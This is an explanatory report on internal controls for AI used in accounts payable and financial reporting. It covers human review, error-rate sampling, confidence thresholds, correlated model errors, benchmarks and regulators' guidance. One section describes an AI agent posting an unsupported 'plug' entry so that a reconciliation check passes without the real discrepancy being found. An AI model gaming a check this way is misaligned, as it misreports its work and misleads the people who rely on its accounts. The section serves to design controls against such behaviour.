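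The reviewer also needs a stated threshold for investigating a difference. An auditor cannot test whether a manager followed the instruction "look for anything unusual", because two careful managers could reasonably disagree about what is unusual. If the instruction is to investigate every difference in quantity and every price difference above 2 per cent, another person can repeat the review and check whether the manager followed it. The alert adds that the level of detail matters. If the manufacturer spends $3 million a month on supplies, even a conscientious manager who reviews only the monthly total will not notice an overcharge of $800, which is less than 0.03 per cent of it.

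If the reviewer finds a difference, she must be able to reject the match and stop the payment. That depends partly on her software permissions and partly on who her boss is. If she reports to the executive who promised the board that AI would halve the cost of accounts payable, she may hesitate to send back 200 invoices. COSO recommends separating the people who can configure an AI system from those who approve or review its output. Otherwise, the same person could loosen the matching rules and then approve the invoices that passed.

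Finally, the manager should record what she compared, which differences she found and what she did about them. COSO suggests attaching the reason for an override to the transaction and, for forecasts and other judgements, recording cases where reviewers disagree. These records help management as well as auditors. Deloitte lists the percentage of outputs that people override among the figures a company should monitor. If separate tests show that the model misreads one delivery note in a hundred, and the manager has approved 5,000 invoices without rejecting any, she has almost certainly missed some errors.

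Even a review that meets all of these conditions can fail. Experiments have found that attentive reviewers still accept wrong suggestions from a machine. But the conditions let an auditor test how good a review was by repeating the manager's comparison on some of the invoices she approved and some she rejected.

### Opening every invoice, a sample or only the exceptions

According to COSO, human-in-the-loop review can range from full re-performance of the AI's work to risk-based sampling of exceptions. In practice, these differ greatly. The manufacturer's 60,000 invoices a year come to 5,000 a month. Suppose the model misreads 1 per cent of the delivery notes, or 50 a month. It also marks 300 readings a month as doubtful, including 40 of the 50 errors. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to compare one invoice with the original documents and, generously, that she catches every error she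 looks at.

| What the reviewer opens | Invoices a month | Hours | Errors caught, on average | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every invoice | 5,000 | 250 | 50 | 0 |
| A random sample of 5 per cent | 250 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Only the doubtful readings | 300 | 15 | 40 | 10 |

With full re-performance, the company has evidence independent of the model for each payment. This takes between one and two full-time clerks, who do much the same work as they did before the company bought the model. It could still be worthwhile for a few weeks while the company learns what the model gets wrong, or permanently for a small number of very large invoices.

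The company can use the random sample to estimate how many errors remain in the invoices that nobody opened, though the sample looks poor in the table because it corrects almost nothing. If the reviewer finds two or three errors among 250 invoices, there are probably dozens more in the rest, and the company can look for them or stop using the model. If the reviewer only corrects the errors she found and lets the other 4,750 payments go ahead, she has not corroborated those payments.

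Reviewing only the exceptions is by far the most efficient of the three approaches in this example, but also the most dangerous if the company misunderstands it. She catches the 40 errors where the model's output showed some uncertainty but misses the ten made with high confidence, which are the errors that made human review seem necessary in the first place. If the model misreads the smudged note with high confidence, the invoice never enters her queue, so she could review the queue perfectly for years without seeing that kind of error.

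A company can improve the queue by choosing exceptions on grounds other than the model's confidence. In one of COSO's examples, a system that extracts discount terms from supplier contracts returned "no discount" because a new supplier's wording was unusual. The company began to flag every new document layout automatically and set aside a day each quarter to check the extractions for all its active suppliers. The manufacturer could likewise flag handwritten notes, new suppliers and any invoice above $50,000.

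It could also combine the approaches by checking all the exceptions and a random sample of everything else. COSO recommends a similar approach for automated posting, with reviewers handling exceptions and the company periodically repeating the reconciliation by hand. The sample will catch few of the ten confident errors, but it can reveal that such errors exist. Sampling only the exceptions, which is at the lightest end of COSO's range, would not reveal them.

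### Decisions about people

Legislators and courts have faced a similar question about how much a person must do before a decision affecting an individual counts as human. Their answers rarely apply to a supplier's invoice, but they can matter a great deal if the same finance department dismisses an employee because a model flagged an expense claim as false.

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, another law permits it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Even then, the person usually has the right to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

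A company cannot use the word "solely" to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on each decision. Europe's data protection authorities ruled out such token human involvement in guidelines that they revised in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The PCAOB's staff set out nearly the same conditions for a review of accounting figures, though to protect investors rather than the person whom the decision affects.

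In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice took this further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA sold banks scores estimating how likely a person was to repay a loan. After a bank refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. But the German court that referred the case had observed that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would owe her Article 22's protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would claim not to have decided anything.

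The judgment shifts attention from who formally decides to how that person behaves. By analogy, one way to assess the manager's use of the manufacturer's fraud model is to look at how often she departs from the score. If she holds every invoice above 0.7 and releases every invoice below it, the decision is automated in practice. The analogy has limits, because following the score every time would also be reasonable if the score were always right. A low rate of disagreement is therefore a reason to look more closely at her review, but it doesn't prove that the review is a formality.

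Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Companies have long used the same control for large payments, which need two signatures.

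The high-risk category includes software that decides whom to hire or dismiss and software that judges individuals' creditworthiness. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the credit category, and matching suppliers' invoices isn't on the list. Article 14 was due to apply to listed uses such as employment from August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

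California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, treat a human as involved only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. In 2025 the legislature passed SB 7, a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relied mainly on software would have needed a reviewer to gather other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation or the employee's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill as too broad. In 2026 California adopted a law on firing decisions made by AI alone.

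SB 7's requirement to gather other evidence is the closest legal parallel to opening the warehouse's record. Someone who reads the software's report on an employee and agrees with it has exercised some judgement, but the employee may have a good explanation that is not in the report.

### What the British regulator found

Financial firms already have many people overseeing automated decisions, but their British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), is not entirely satisfied with the result. The FCA supervises how banks, insurers and investment firms treat customers and markets. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement from its supervision, its contact with the industry and its own AI testing programmes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest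 Thinking* (2026) reports that the publication contains 20 short case studies and covers both tools that support staff decisions and systems that act alone.

The FCA warns that adding human review does not automatically reduce risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Firms can come to rely on manual checks that give false comfort while problems in the model or its governance remain. Review can also become a formality in which nobody really challenges the output. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA considers it good practice to keep human oversight meaningful. Some of the firms the regulator criticises had introduced AI tools before setting up any governance, so there was no clear route for challenging a decision when risks emerged.

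If a reviewer keeps finding the same error, the firm should fix its cause. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that firms should not rely too heavily on a person stepping in to prevent bad outcomes, and should consider whether to change the model or how they use it. If the finance manager corrects a misread delivery note from the same supplier every week, the manufacturer should improve the scans, change the prompt or ask the supplier for electronic notes. Otherwise, the next reviewer will have to catch the same error. Mondaq adds that the regulator wants compliance, risk and internal audit staff to have the expertise to challenge AI and the authority to intervene.

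The publication creates no new rules, and its examples are illustrations, so they do not establish how common box-ticking is. It also covers regulated financial services, not manufacturers' accounts, and in financial services the harm usually falls on customers. It is still useful evidence because the regulator has supervisory access to firms and no product to sell.

The fourth AI survey by the Bank of England and the same regulator suggests how many firms the warning might concern. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The survey describes only the firms that took part, not the whole sector, and does not show how carefully those people check the agents' output.

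### Cost and speed

The obvious objection to human review is that it uses up the savings. In the invoice example, opening every invoice takes 250 hours a month, which at $40 an hour comes to $10,000, or $2 per invoice, on top of the cost of the model. Review also delays processing. Software can match an invoice within seconds of its arrival at midnight, but the invoice then waits until someone comes to work, and a supplier's discount for early payment may lapse in the meantime. Reviewers may also be hard to find. KPMG reports that finance leaders who have been compiling central catalogues of their AI agents and uses often find it easier to build the catalogue than to staff the team that must review it.

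Supporters of human review answer that they never proposed checking everything equally. COSO wants enough documentation to trace what happened, but not so much that it recreates the burden AI was supposed to remove. Deloitte similarly recommends matching human involvement to the risk of each use. As a rough example, if 1 per cent of readings are wrong and a check costs $2, checking an invoice pays for itself when an undetected error would cost more than $200 on average. The manufacturer would then check the invoice for $8,000 of seals from a new supplier, which might not refund an overpayment, but might not check a $90 bill for printer paper.

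They can also point out that a company may need to review a generative model's work only once. KPMG reports that some early adopters use AI to write code, because the finished code gives the same result each time and auditors can verify it. An accountant who understands the matching rules can review and test such a program before the company uses it, and then it runs like any other fixed-rule control. This works well for matching and reconciliation, where someone can write down the rule. It doesn't help much with the smudged delivery note, because nobody has managed to write a rule for reading bad handwriting.

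Reviewing invoices in proportion to risk also has a weakness. To decide that an invoice is low-risk, the company needs to know how often the model errs on similar invoices and how large the errors are, which it cannot learn if nobody reviews them. A dishonest supplier may also discover the review limit and send ten $90 bills to stay under it. The company therefore has to review a random sample of small, ordinary invoices, including ones the model did not flag as uncertain.

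## Measured error rates can replace item-by-item review

A company can use a random sample to estimate how many errors remain in the invoices that nobody opened, then decide whether it can tolerate that number. Supporters of measurement think companies should base their reliance on this estimate. If the manufacturer knows that its model misreads fewer than one delivery note in a thousand, it gains little by paying a clerk to check them all, and it probably never knew the clerk's error rate as precisely.

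Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of senior finance staff, has built a framework for ICFR on this idea. Its Committee on Corporate Reporting, whose members are controllers and chief accounting officers at large public companies, wrote the framework with input from academics. FEI's public summary, *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?*, explains that the people who oversee an AI system often cannot inspect the logic behind its output, so the committee focuses on testing the output itself. Companies can use four approaches, alone or together: a human in the loop, performance testing, comparison between models, and continuous monitoring with data analytics. The choice depends on the company's risks and on what it uses AI for.

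COSO lists the same four approaches and adds third-party validation, in which an outsider reviews or certifies the model. It recommends this especially for high-risk uses and vendor systems. FEI is one of COSO's five sponsoring associations, so the agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The committee's members also run the departments that would save money if auditors accepted measurement in place of review, although they would have to answer for the accounts if measurement failed.

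Both lists still include human review, so neither organisation claims that measurement can always replace it. But COSO suggests that the meaning of "control failure" may have to change. When the invoice match passes a bad invoice, someone can find the fault in the rule or the data, but a generative model will give some wrong answers even at its best. COSO expects companies to rely increasingly on tolerances for measures such as accuracy, bias and data leakage, instead of a single pass or fail. On this view, the control fails when errors exceed the tolerance, so one misread delivery note is not in itself a failure.

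### Testing a model against known answers

To test its model, the manufacturer first has to decide what counts as an error. Reading 180 as 200 is clearly an error. So is skipping the second page of a delivery note, and COSO wants tests to cover completeness as well as accuracy. The manufacturer then picks past delivery notes at random, and a clerk establishes the right quantities from the warehouse's records without seeing what the model read. The manufacturer runs the model on the same notes and counts the differences.

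The company should also deliberately collect some difficult notes, such as faxes, handwritten notes and notes from suppliers who count in boxes. These show where the model fails, but only the random notes show how often it will fail in ordinary work. If the company combines 100 difficult notes with 200 random ones, the resulting percentage is not the error rate for either group.

Suppose the model gets every random note right. That does not make its error rate zero, because a small sample can easily miss a rare error. If the true error rate is p, the chance that one random item is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that n items are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The company looks for the error rate at which a clean sample would be just unlikely enough to rule that rate out. At a confidence level C, this means solving (1 − p)^n = 1 − C, which gives an upper bound of

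p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

| Items checked, all correct | Confidence | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors this allows in 60,000 invoices | Clerk's time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90% | 8.8% | about 5,300 | 1¼ hours |
| 299 | 95% | 1% | 600 | 15 hours |
| 2,995 | 95% | 0.1% | 60 | 150 hours |

Auditors commonly test about 25 examples of a control that a person performs many times a day. A model that reads 60,000 delivery notes a year could get all 25 sampled notes right and still misread more than 5,000 over the year. When a sample contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 divided by the number of items tested. Reducing that bound to a tenth therefore takes roughly ten times as many items.

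The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the error rate were 1 per cent or more, there would be less than a one-in-twenty chance of finding no errors in a sample of 299. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The formula applies only to samples with no errors. A single error among the 299 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and to keep the bound at 1 per cent the company would have needed a sample of 473 with no more than one error.

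The measured error rate is reliable only if the clerk's answers are right and the sample is random. If she leaves out illegible notes because she can't determine the right answer, she removes the ones the model is most likely to get wrong.

### Rare errors in large invoices

An error rate gives every invoice equal weight, whether it is a $90 bill for printer paper or a $90,000 bill for machine parts. Suppose the manufacturer's 60,000 invoices total $36 million a year, and the average misreading changes the recorded amount by $60. An error rate of 1 per cent would then produce 600 errors worth $36,000 in total, or 0.1 per cent of purchases. Investors almost certainly wouldn't be concerned by that total, though the treasurer might be.

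A low average error rate can hide errors in the largest invoices. Suppose 120 of the invoices exceed $50,000 and together make up $12 million, a third of the spending. A random sample of 299 invoices will probably contain none of them. The model could misread every large invoice, perhaps because large orders arrive with a different form, and the sample could still show no errors. Since a material weakness depends on what could go wrong as well as on what did, an auditor should not accept that sample as evidence about large invoices.

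The usual remedy is to stratify, which means dividing the invoices into groups and sampling each group separately. Here the company can review all 120 large invoices, which takes six hours a year, and sample the rest. It could also make a separate group for the few invoices that follow a change in a supplier's bank details.

Alternatively, the company can weight the sample by value. It picks dollars at random instead of invoices and checks the invoice each dollar belongs to, so a $100,000 invoice is 250 times as likely to be picked as a $400 one. If 299 random dollars all belong to correct invoices, the company can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the dollars are in incorrect ones. One per cent is still $360,000, so the bound may not be tight enough.

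When a sample is weighted by invoice value, the values should come from a source other than the model, such as the original orders. If the model reads an $80,000 invoice as $80, weighting by that reading makes the invoice a thousand times less likely to be sampled, so the sample will tend to miss the debts that the books understate.

### Setting a threshold for automatic posting

In COSO's example, described earlier, an agent reconciles accounts and posts entries without review, relying on a "validated threshold" for its confidence. COSO doesn't explain how to validate the threshold, but the same arithmetic can be used to do so.

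The manufacturer could take 3,000 past items that accountants have already matched from the original documents, have the agent match them again without posting anything, and record the agent's confidence in each match. The manufacturer could then count how many items the agent would have posted at various confidence thresholds, and how many of those would have been wrong. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

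| Threshold | Posted automatically | Wrong postings | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2,700 | 27 | 1.4% | 300 |
| 0.90 | 2,400 | 5 | 0.44% | 600 |
| 0.95 | 1,800 | 0 | 0.17% | 1,200 |
| 0.99 | 900 | 0 | 0.33% | 2,100 |

If the company tolerates wrong postings in at most 0.2 per cent of items, only the 0.95 threshold qualifies. The stricter threshold of 0.99 does no worse in the test, but it leaves only 900 items as evidence, too few to show that the error rate is within the limit. To use it, the company would have to test more items.

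The agent's confidence score is not a probability. At 0.80 it was right 99 per cent of the time in this test, but another system might be right only 70 per cent of the time at the same score. The company has to measure how often the agent is right at each score, and measure again when the model changes. It should also test its chosen threshold on a fresh set of items, because it picked the best-looking of four and that result may partly have been luck.

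With 5,000 items a month, a threshold of 0.95 sends about 2,000 to people, along with any others that break a company policy. Such a policy might cover new suppliers, amounts above $50,000 and entries in a month already closed. The company can use it to deal with rare, expensive errors that a threshold based on averages would let through.

The people who work through the queue have a motive to shorten it by lowering the threshold. COSO names "threshold creep" as a risk, and the table shows why it can be hard to see. If someone lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 during a busy close, the error rate over all automatic postings rises only to about 0.2 per cent. But all five errors are among the 600 newly admitted items, an error rate of 0.8 per cent. The company would automatically post another 1,000 items a month and get about eight of them wrong.

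Requiring several people to approve a change makes this less likely. COSO also wants companies to lock the configuration, and lists a register of thresholds among the documents they might keep. When a company samples postings after a change, it should draw most of the sample from the newly admitted items, because a sample of all postings would consist mainly of easy ones.

Auditors will probably ask for these records. In *AI for ICFR*, Elggren, Qiu and Norton (2026) say that evidence for processes people only monitor includes exception logs, the history of changes to settings and proof that someone resolved alerts promptly. All three work at Crowe, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI governance. They would let AI extract and match data within set rules, with periodic review. They put manual journal entries and fair-value estimates in a higher tier, where a person approves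 each output before the company uses it. They also report that agents that people only supervise are not yet common in financial processes.

### Asking a second model

The manufacturer could check every delivery note cheaply by having two models read it and sending a person only the notes on which the models disagree. If each model misreads 1 per cent of notes and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one note in 10,000. That is six notes a year, compared with 600 for a single model.

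The result of that calculation depends almost entirely on the two models making errors independently. If the second model makes the same mistake on half of the notes that the first misreads, the comparison misses 300 errors a year instead of six. Both models may well read the smudged 180 as 200 because 200 is the quantity on the order.

Studies of language models suggest that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another and 20 on a résumé-rating task. Pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer. Some of this agreement was unsurprising, as with two Meta models, one of which builds on the other. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection between them, gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate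 models had more strongly correlated errors, so buying two of the best models does not prevent shared errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For human forecasters, it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. The correlation is probably lower in accounts payable than in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, whereas the quantity on a delivery note is already settled.

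Multiple-choice questions offer a closer comparison because they have fixed answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The errors usually came from a wrong option that looked plausible, as the 200 on the order did.

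The same test gives some support for comparing the models' answers, though not for voting on them. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so a company that opens the documents whenever the models disagree can catch errors that a vote would miss. With 15 models, however, at least one would differ from the others on a large share of the invoices, and the review queue would grow.

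COSO's version also allows companies to compare the model's output with that of an ordinary program, which is often the better choice. A program can check that quantity times price equals the total, or compare the model's reading with the warehouse's count. It has its own faults, but it isn't trained on old delivery notes, so they can't bias it toward an answer of 200.

### When the test result goes out of date

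A clean sample shows how the model handled the documents in it, but the company wants to know how the model will handle next month's documents. By then, suppliers may have redesigned their forms, the business may have started buying different goods, or the vendor may have replaced the model.

Monitoring is meant to detect such changes, and some of it can be done without knowing the correct answers. If the model normally marks about 300 of 5,000 readings a month as doubtful, chance alone will rarely move that number outside the range of 250 to 350. A jump to 500 suggests that something has changed in the documents or the system. A fall to 100 deserves equal attention, because the model may have become more confident without becoming more accurate. COSO recommends watching for shifts in confidence scores for this reason, and Elggren and colleagues recommend tracking the rate of exceptions.

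Someone has to keep checking items to find out whether accuracy itself has changed, and a change can take months to detect. Suppose the manufacturer's clerk checks 250 random readings a month and the model's usual error rate is 1 per cent, so she finds two or three errors in a typical month. If the company investigates whenever she finds six or more, it will have a false alarm in about 4 per cent of months. But if the error rate doubles, she will find six or more in only about 38 per cent of months, so the doubling could easily go unnoticed for a quarter. A larger sample would reveal it sooner but cost more.

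In one of COSO's example rules, a company retrains a forecasting model or returns to an earlier version when the model misses the actual figures by more than its tolerance for two periods in a row. In another, for a model that monitors expenses, the trigger is a fall in either precision (the share of flagged claims that are wrong) or recall (the share of wrong claims that the model flags). People then test the new version side by side with the old one before it goes live. Agreeing on the trigger beforehand is useful because otherwise a team that likes its model can usually find a reason to delay.

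Vendor updates are harder to handle because the customer may not hear about them. In COSO's case of the missing contract clauses, the legal team learned of its vendor's update from a quarterly check. If the manufacturer also checked quarterly, it could process as many as 15,000 invoices before it noticed an update. It could instead store a few hundred delivery notes with known answers and run them through the model every night. If readings that had been steady for months all change on the same night, the vendor has probably altered something. The test takes little work because a program can compare the answers, but the stored notes become outdated and don't test how the model handles a new form.

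COSO's other examples show how ordinary such failures can be. A system for finding duplicate supplier records stopped catching them when new suppliers' amounts arrived in a local currency format. At another company, fuel surcharges disappeared from the cost reports after a carrier changed the layout of its data. No test on the old formats could have predicted either failure. If the manufacturer buys a German subsidiary, the model will have to read delivery notes on which "1.250" means 1,250, and 2,995 correct readings of American notes would not show that it can.

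Fraud violates a basic assumption of the formula, that future invoices will resemble those in the sample. A dishonest supplier looks for a document that the model will misread and then sends it repeatedly. A bound of 0.1 per cent on honest invoices is therefore almost no guide to the error rate on invoices designed to get through. The company needs to test for these by deliberately attacking its own system, as in the simulated adversarial exercises that COSO includes among its separate evaluations.

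### Passing the check without doing the work

A measured error rate is reliable only if the check used to measure it distinguishes correct work from incorrect work. Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile the bank account and counts the task as done when the difference between the ledger and the bank statement reaches zero. If the agent finds an unexplained difference of $800, it can trace it to the overpaid seals invoice or post it to miscellaneous expenses. Both bring the difference to zero, so the company would record a success rate of 100 per cent either way.

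A plug is an unsupported entry posted to make accounts reconcile. People have long used plugs to meet deadlines, and an AI agent can do the same without intending to deceive. If its training rewarded it for passing checks, and a plug passes the check, the training can't teach it to distinguish a plug from a correct entry. Testing more reconciliations wouldn't help, because they would all pass.

The company can check the evidence for each entry as well as the balance, and take extra samples from the accounts where plugs tend to end up. It can also keep some of its checks hidden from the agent and the people who tune it. These steps make measurement more expensive, because an accountant needs longer to judge whether an entry has proper support than to see whether two totals agree.

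### How well models keep books

Models do much worse on whole accounting tasks than on reading a single number. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts, accruing expenses, posting transactions and producing reports. Mercor, which supplies expert-written tests and training data to AI developers, built the benchmark with Ramp, which sells finance software. The tasks are spread over ten simulated businesses, each with an accounting system, spreadsheets, PDFs and other files. Accounting experts wrote and solved every task and listed the criteria for grading it. These criteria give some protection against plugs, which are unsupported entries made to force accounts to balance, because graders can look beyond the final balance.

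Claude Fable 5 met the most criteria, 56.4 per cent on average, followed by Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6 per cent. The results for complete tasks matter more for a control. By the usual definition of these measures, a model passes a task "at 8" if at least one of eight attempts is fully correct. Muse Spark 1.1 did best, passing 21.5 per cent of tasks. On the stricter measure, which requires all eight attempts to succeed, no model scored above 2.6 per cent, or about four of the 160 tasks.

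The gap between 21.5 and 2.6 per cent matters when deciding whether to rely on the model without review. A model that closes the books correctly once in eight attempts is useful to an accountant who can recognise the correct attempt, but a company that wants no human review needs the model to be right every time. Small error rates also compound over long tasks. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 50-step month-end close without an error only about 60 per cent of the time.

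These results do not rule out relying on a model for a narrow task. Reading a quantity from a delivery note is far easier than closing a month's books, and the manufacturer can measure the model's error rate on its own notes. Outsiders also cannot inspect the benchmark's tasks, and its makers have a commercial interest in the subject. The scores date from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

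*FinMaster* (2025) tested models on financial work from bookkeeping to auditing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed a bank transfer when it calculated cash, GPT-4.1 left prepaid expenses out of the assets, and DeepSeek-V3 added interest that the company did not owe. Developers have since replaced these models, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how often current ones fail, but the kinds of errors it recorded still show why one measure isn't enough. A simple program can usually detect a missing asset because the balance sheet won't balance. If a model invents interest and records both the expense and the debt, the balance sheet can still balance, and only someone who looks for the loan agreement will find the error.

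### What bank supervisors ask for

American banks have used statistical models for decades to score borrowers and estimate losses, and their supervisors have had to decide what evidence justifies relying on the models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the subject. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017.

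SR 11-7 is still cited but is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, numbered SR 26-2 in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the old guidance applied to all banking organisations, whereas the agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance is also explicitly voluntary. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticise banks for departing from it, though the agencies can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

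The core of the guidance resembles FEI's approach. A bank compares a model's output with what actually happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis, and considers adjusting or rebuilding the model when the differences exceed the bank's limits. The bank generally validates a model before first use, and it continues monitoring the model as products, customers and markets change. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor keeps its code secret.

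Besides checking outcomes, the agencies want banks to examine whether a model's design makes sense, though they accept that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical in some cases. They ask for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. A manufacturer could do the same by having someone other than the model's sponsor choose the test sample and set the tolerance. The agencies also tell banks to consider the combined risk of all their models, because models that share data or assumptions can make correlated errors across the bank.

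If the manufacturer were a large bank, the guidance would cover only one of its three systems. The learned fraud score would count as a model, which the agencies define as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. The guidance would exclude the invoice match because it follows fixed rules. It would also exclude the system that reads delivery notes, because the agencies left out generative and agentic AI as too new and changing too fast. They told banks to use their existing risk management to decide on controls for such systems, and said they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

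The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the federal government's new name for AI, announced a framework for OCC examiners. The framework (OCC, 2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. It gives the example of a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. For the manufacturer, the tolerable error rate therefore depends on what happens after the model reads the note. A misreading in a draft can be corrected later, but one that releases a payment may be impossible to reverse.

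The OCC's framework imposes no requirements on banks, but it addresses two weaknesses of measured error rates. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. The law firm Steptoe reports in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that the OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough when a system gives varying answers, or when a vendor or a new prompt changes its behaviour. Steptoe advises banks to consider whether their contracts require vendors to notify them of material changes. With such a clause, the manufacturer would at least know when its old test result no longer applied.

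## Human review may be too weak to rely on

Corroboration and measurement both depend on someone who can tell a wrong output from a right one. A manager has to notice the misread delivery note in her queue, and a clerk has to establish the true quantities before anyone can calculate an error rate. Much of the research on reviewers suggests that they often fail at this, especially when the software is better at the task than they are.

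### What policymakers assume about reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and manuals on how people should oversee public-sector algorithms. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a particular prediction, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a score that recommends releasing a defendant. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress the decision-maker's freedom to disagree with the algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can oversee algorithms in these ways.

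Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. Bans on purely automated decisions invite token approvals. Freedom to disagree helps only if people disagree in the right cases, and most of the studies he cites found that they did not. The seven stricter documents do not define meaningful involvement, but they suggest the familiar conditions of authority, understanding and attention to all relevant information. Judges already have the authority. On attention to all relevant information, experiments have found that people still defer to automated systems after being trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

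Human review is difficult partly because organisations buy software to do the work better than their staff can. A manufacturer might buy a model because it reads delivery notes more accurately than its clerks, and then ask one of those clerks to find the model's mistakes. Her job is now harder than before, because the remaining errors are in notes that were difficult even for the model. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

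Green's other objection is that weak oversight can do harm by making a flawed system acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because judges have no reason to look at a score that may never change a sentence. If the score may change a sentence, the judge has to catch its errors, and the court had little evidence that judges can do so.

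An audit committee might refuse to let a model with a 2 per cent error rate approve payments, then agree once someone adds "subject to the manager's review" to the process description. If the manager catches very few of the errors, the error rate will still be close to the 2 per cent that the committee refused to accept. The manager will probably also be blamed for the payments that go wrong.

### Deferring too much and overruling too often

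Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the reviewer does nothing because the software raised no alert, as when the manager never opens an invoice that the fraud model scored as safe. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows a wrong output despite evidence against it, as when the manager approves payment for 200 seals with the warehouse's count of 180 open on her other screen. Green cites a study of London police using live facial recognition, in which officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

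A Mondaq commentary on AI agents describes automation bias as a predictable response to reliable software. When a system is right 99.7 per cent of the time, doubting any particular output can feel irrational. Doubting it can also be unpopular, because a reviewer who refuses to approve something until she understands it holds up everyone else.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. People often prefer their own judgement to an algorithm's, and they tolerate its mistakes less than another person's. A manager who found one absurd misreading might start retyping quantities that the model read correctly. Judges in several parts of the United States have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which has raised detention rates. Aversion may explain only some of this, because judges are also likely to worry about headlines if a defendant they release commits a crime.

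Auditors could trust AI too much or too little. NYSSCPA's *PCAOB's Botic Flags Opportunities and Risks in AI* reports that George Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, warned an American Institute of CPAs conference that AI might threaten auditors' professional scepticism and judgement. He referred to academic studies on trusting the technology too much, but he also expected AI to reduce the risk of missing irregularities. His speech is evidence that the regulator is concerned, but it does not show how often auditors make these mistakes.

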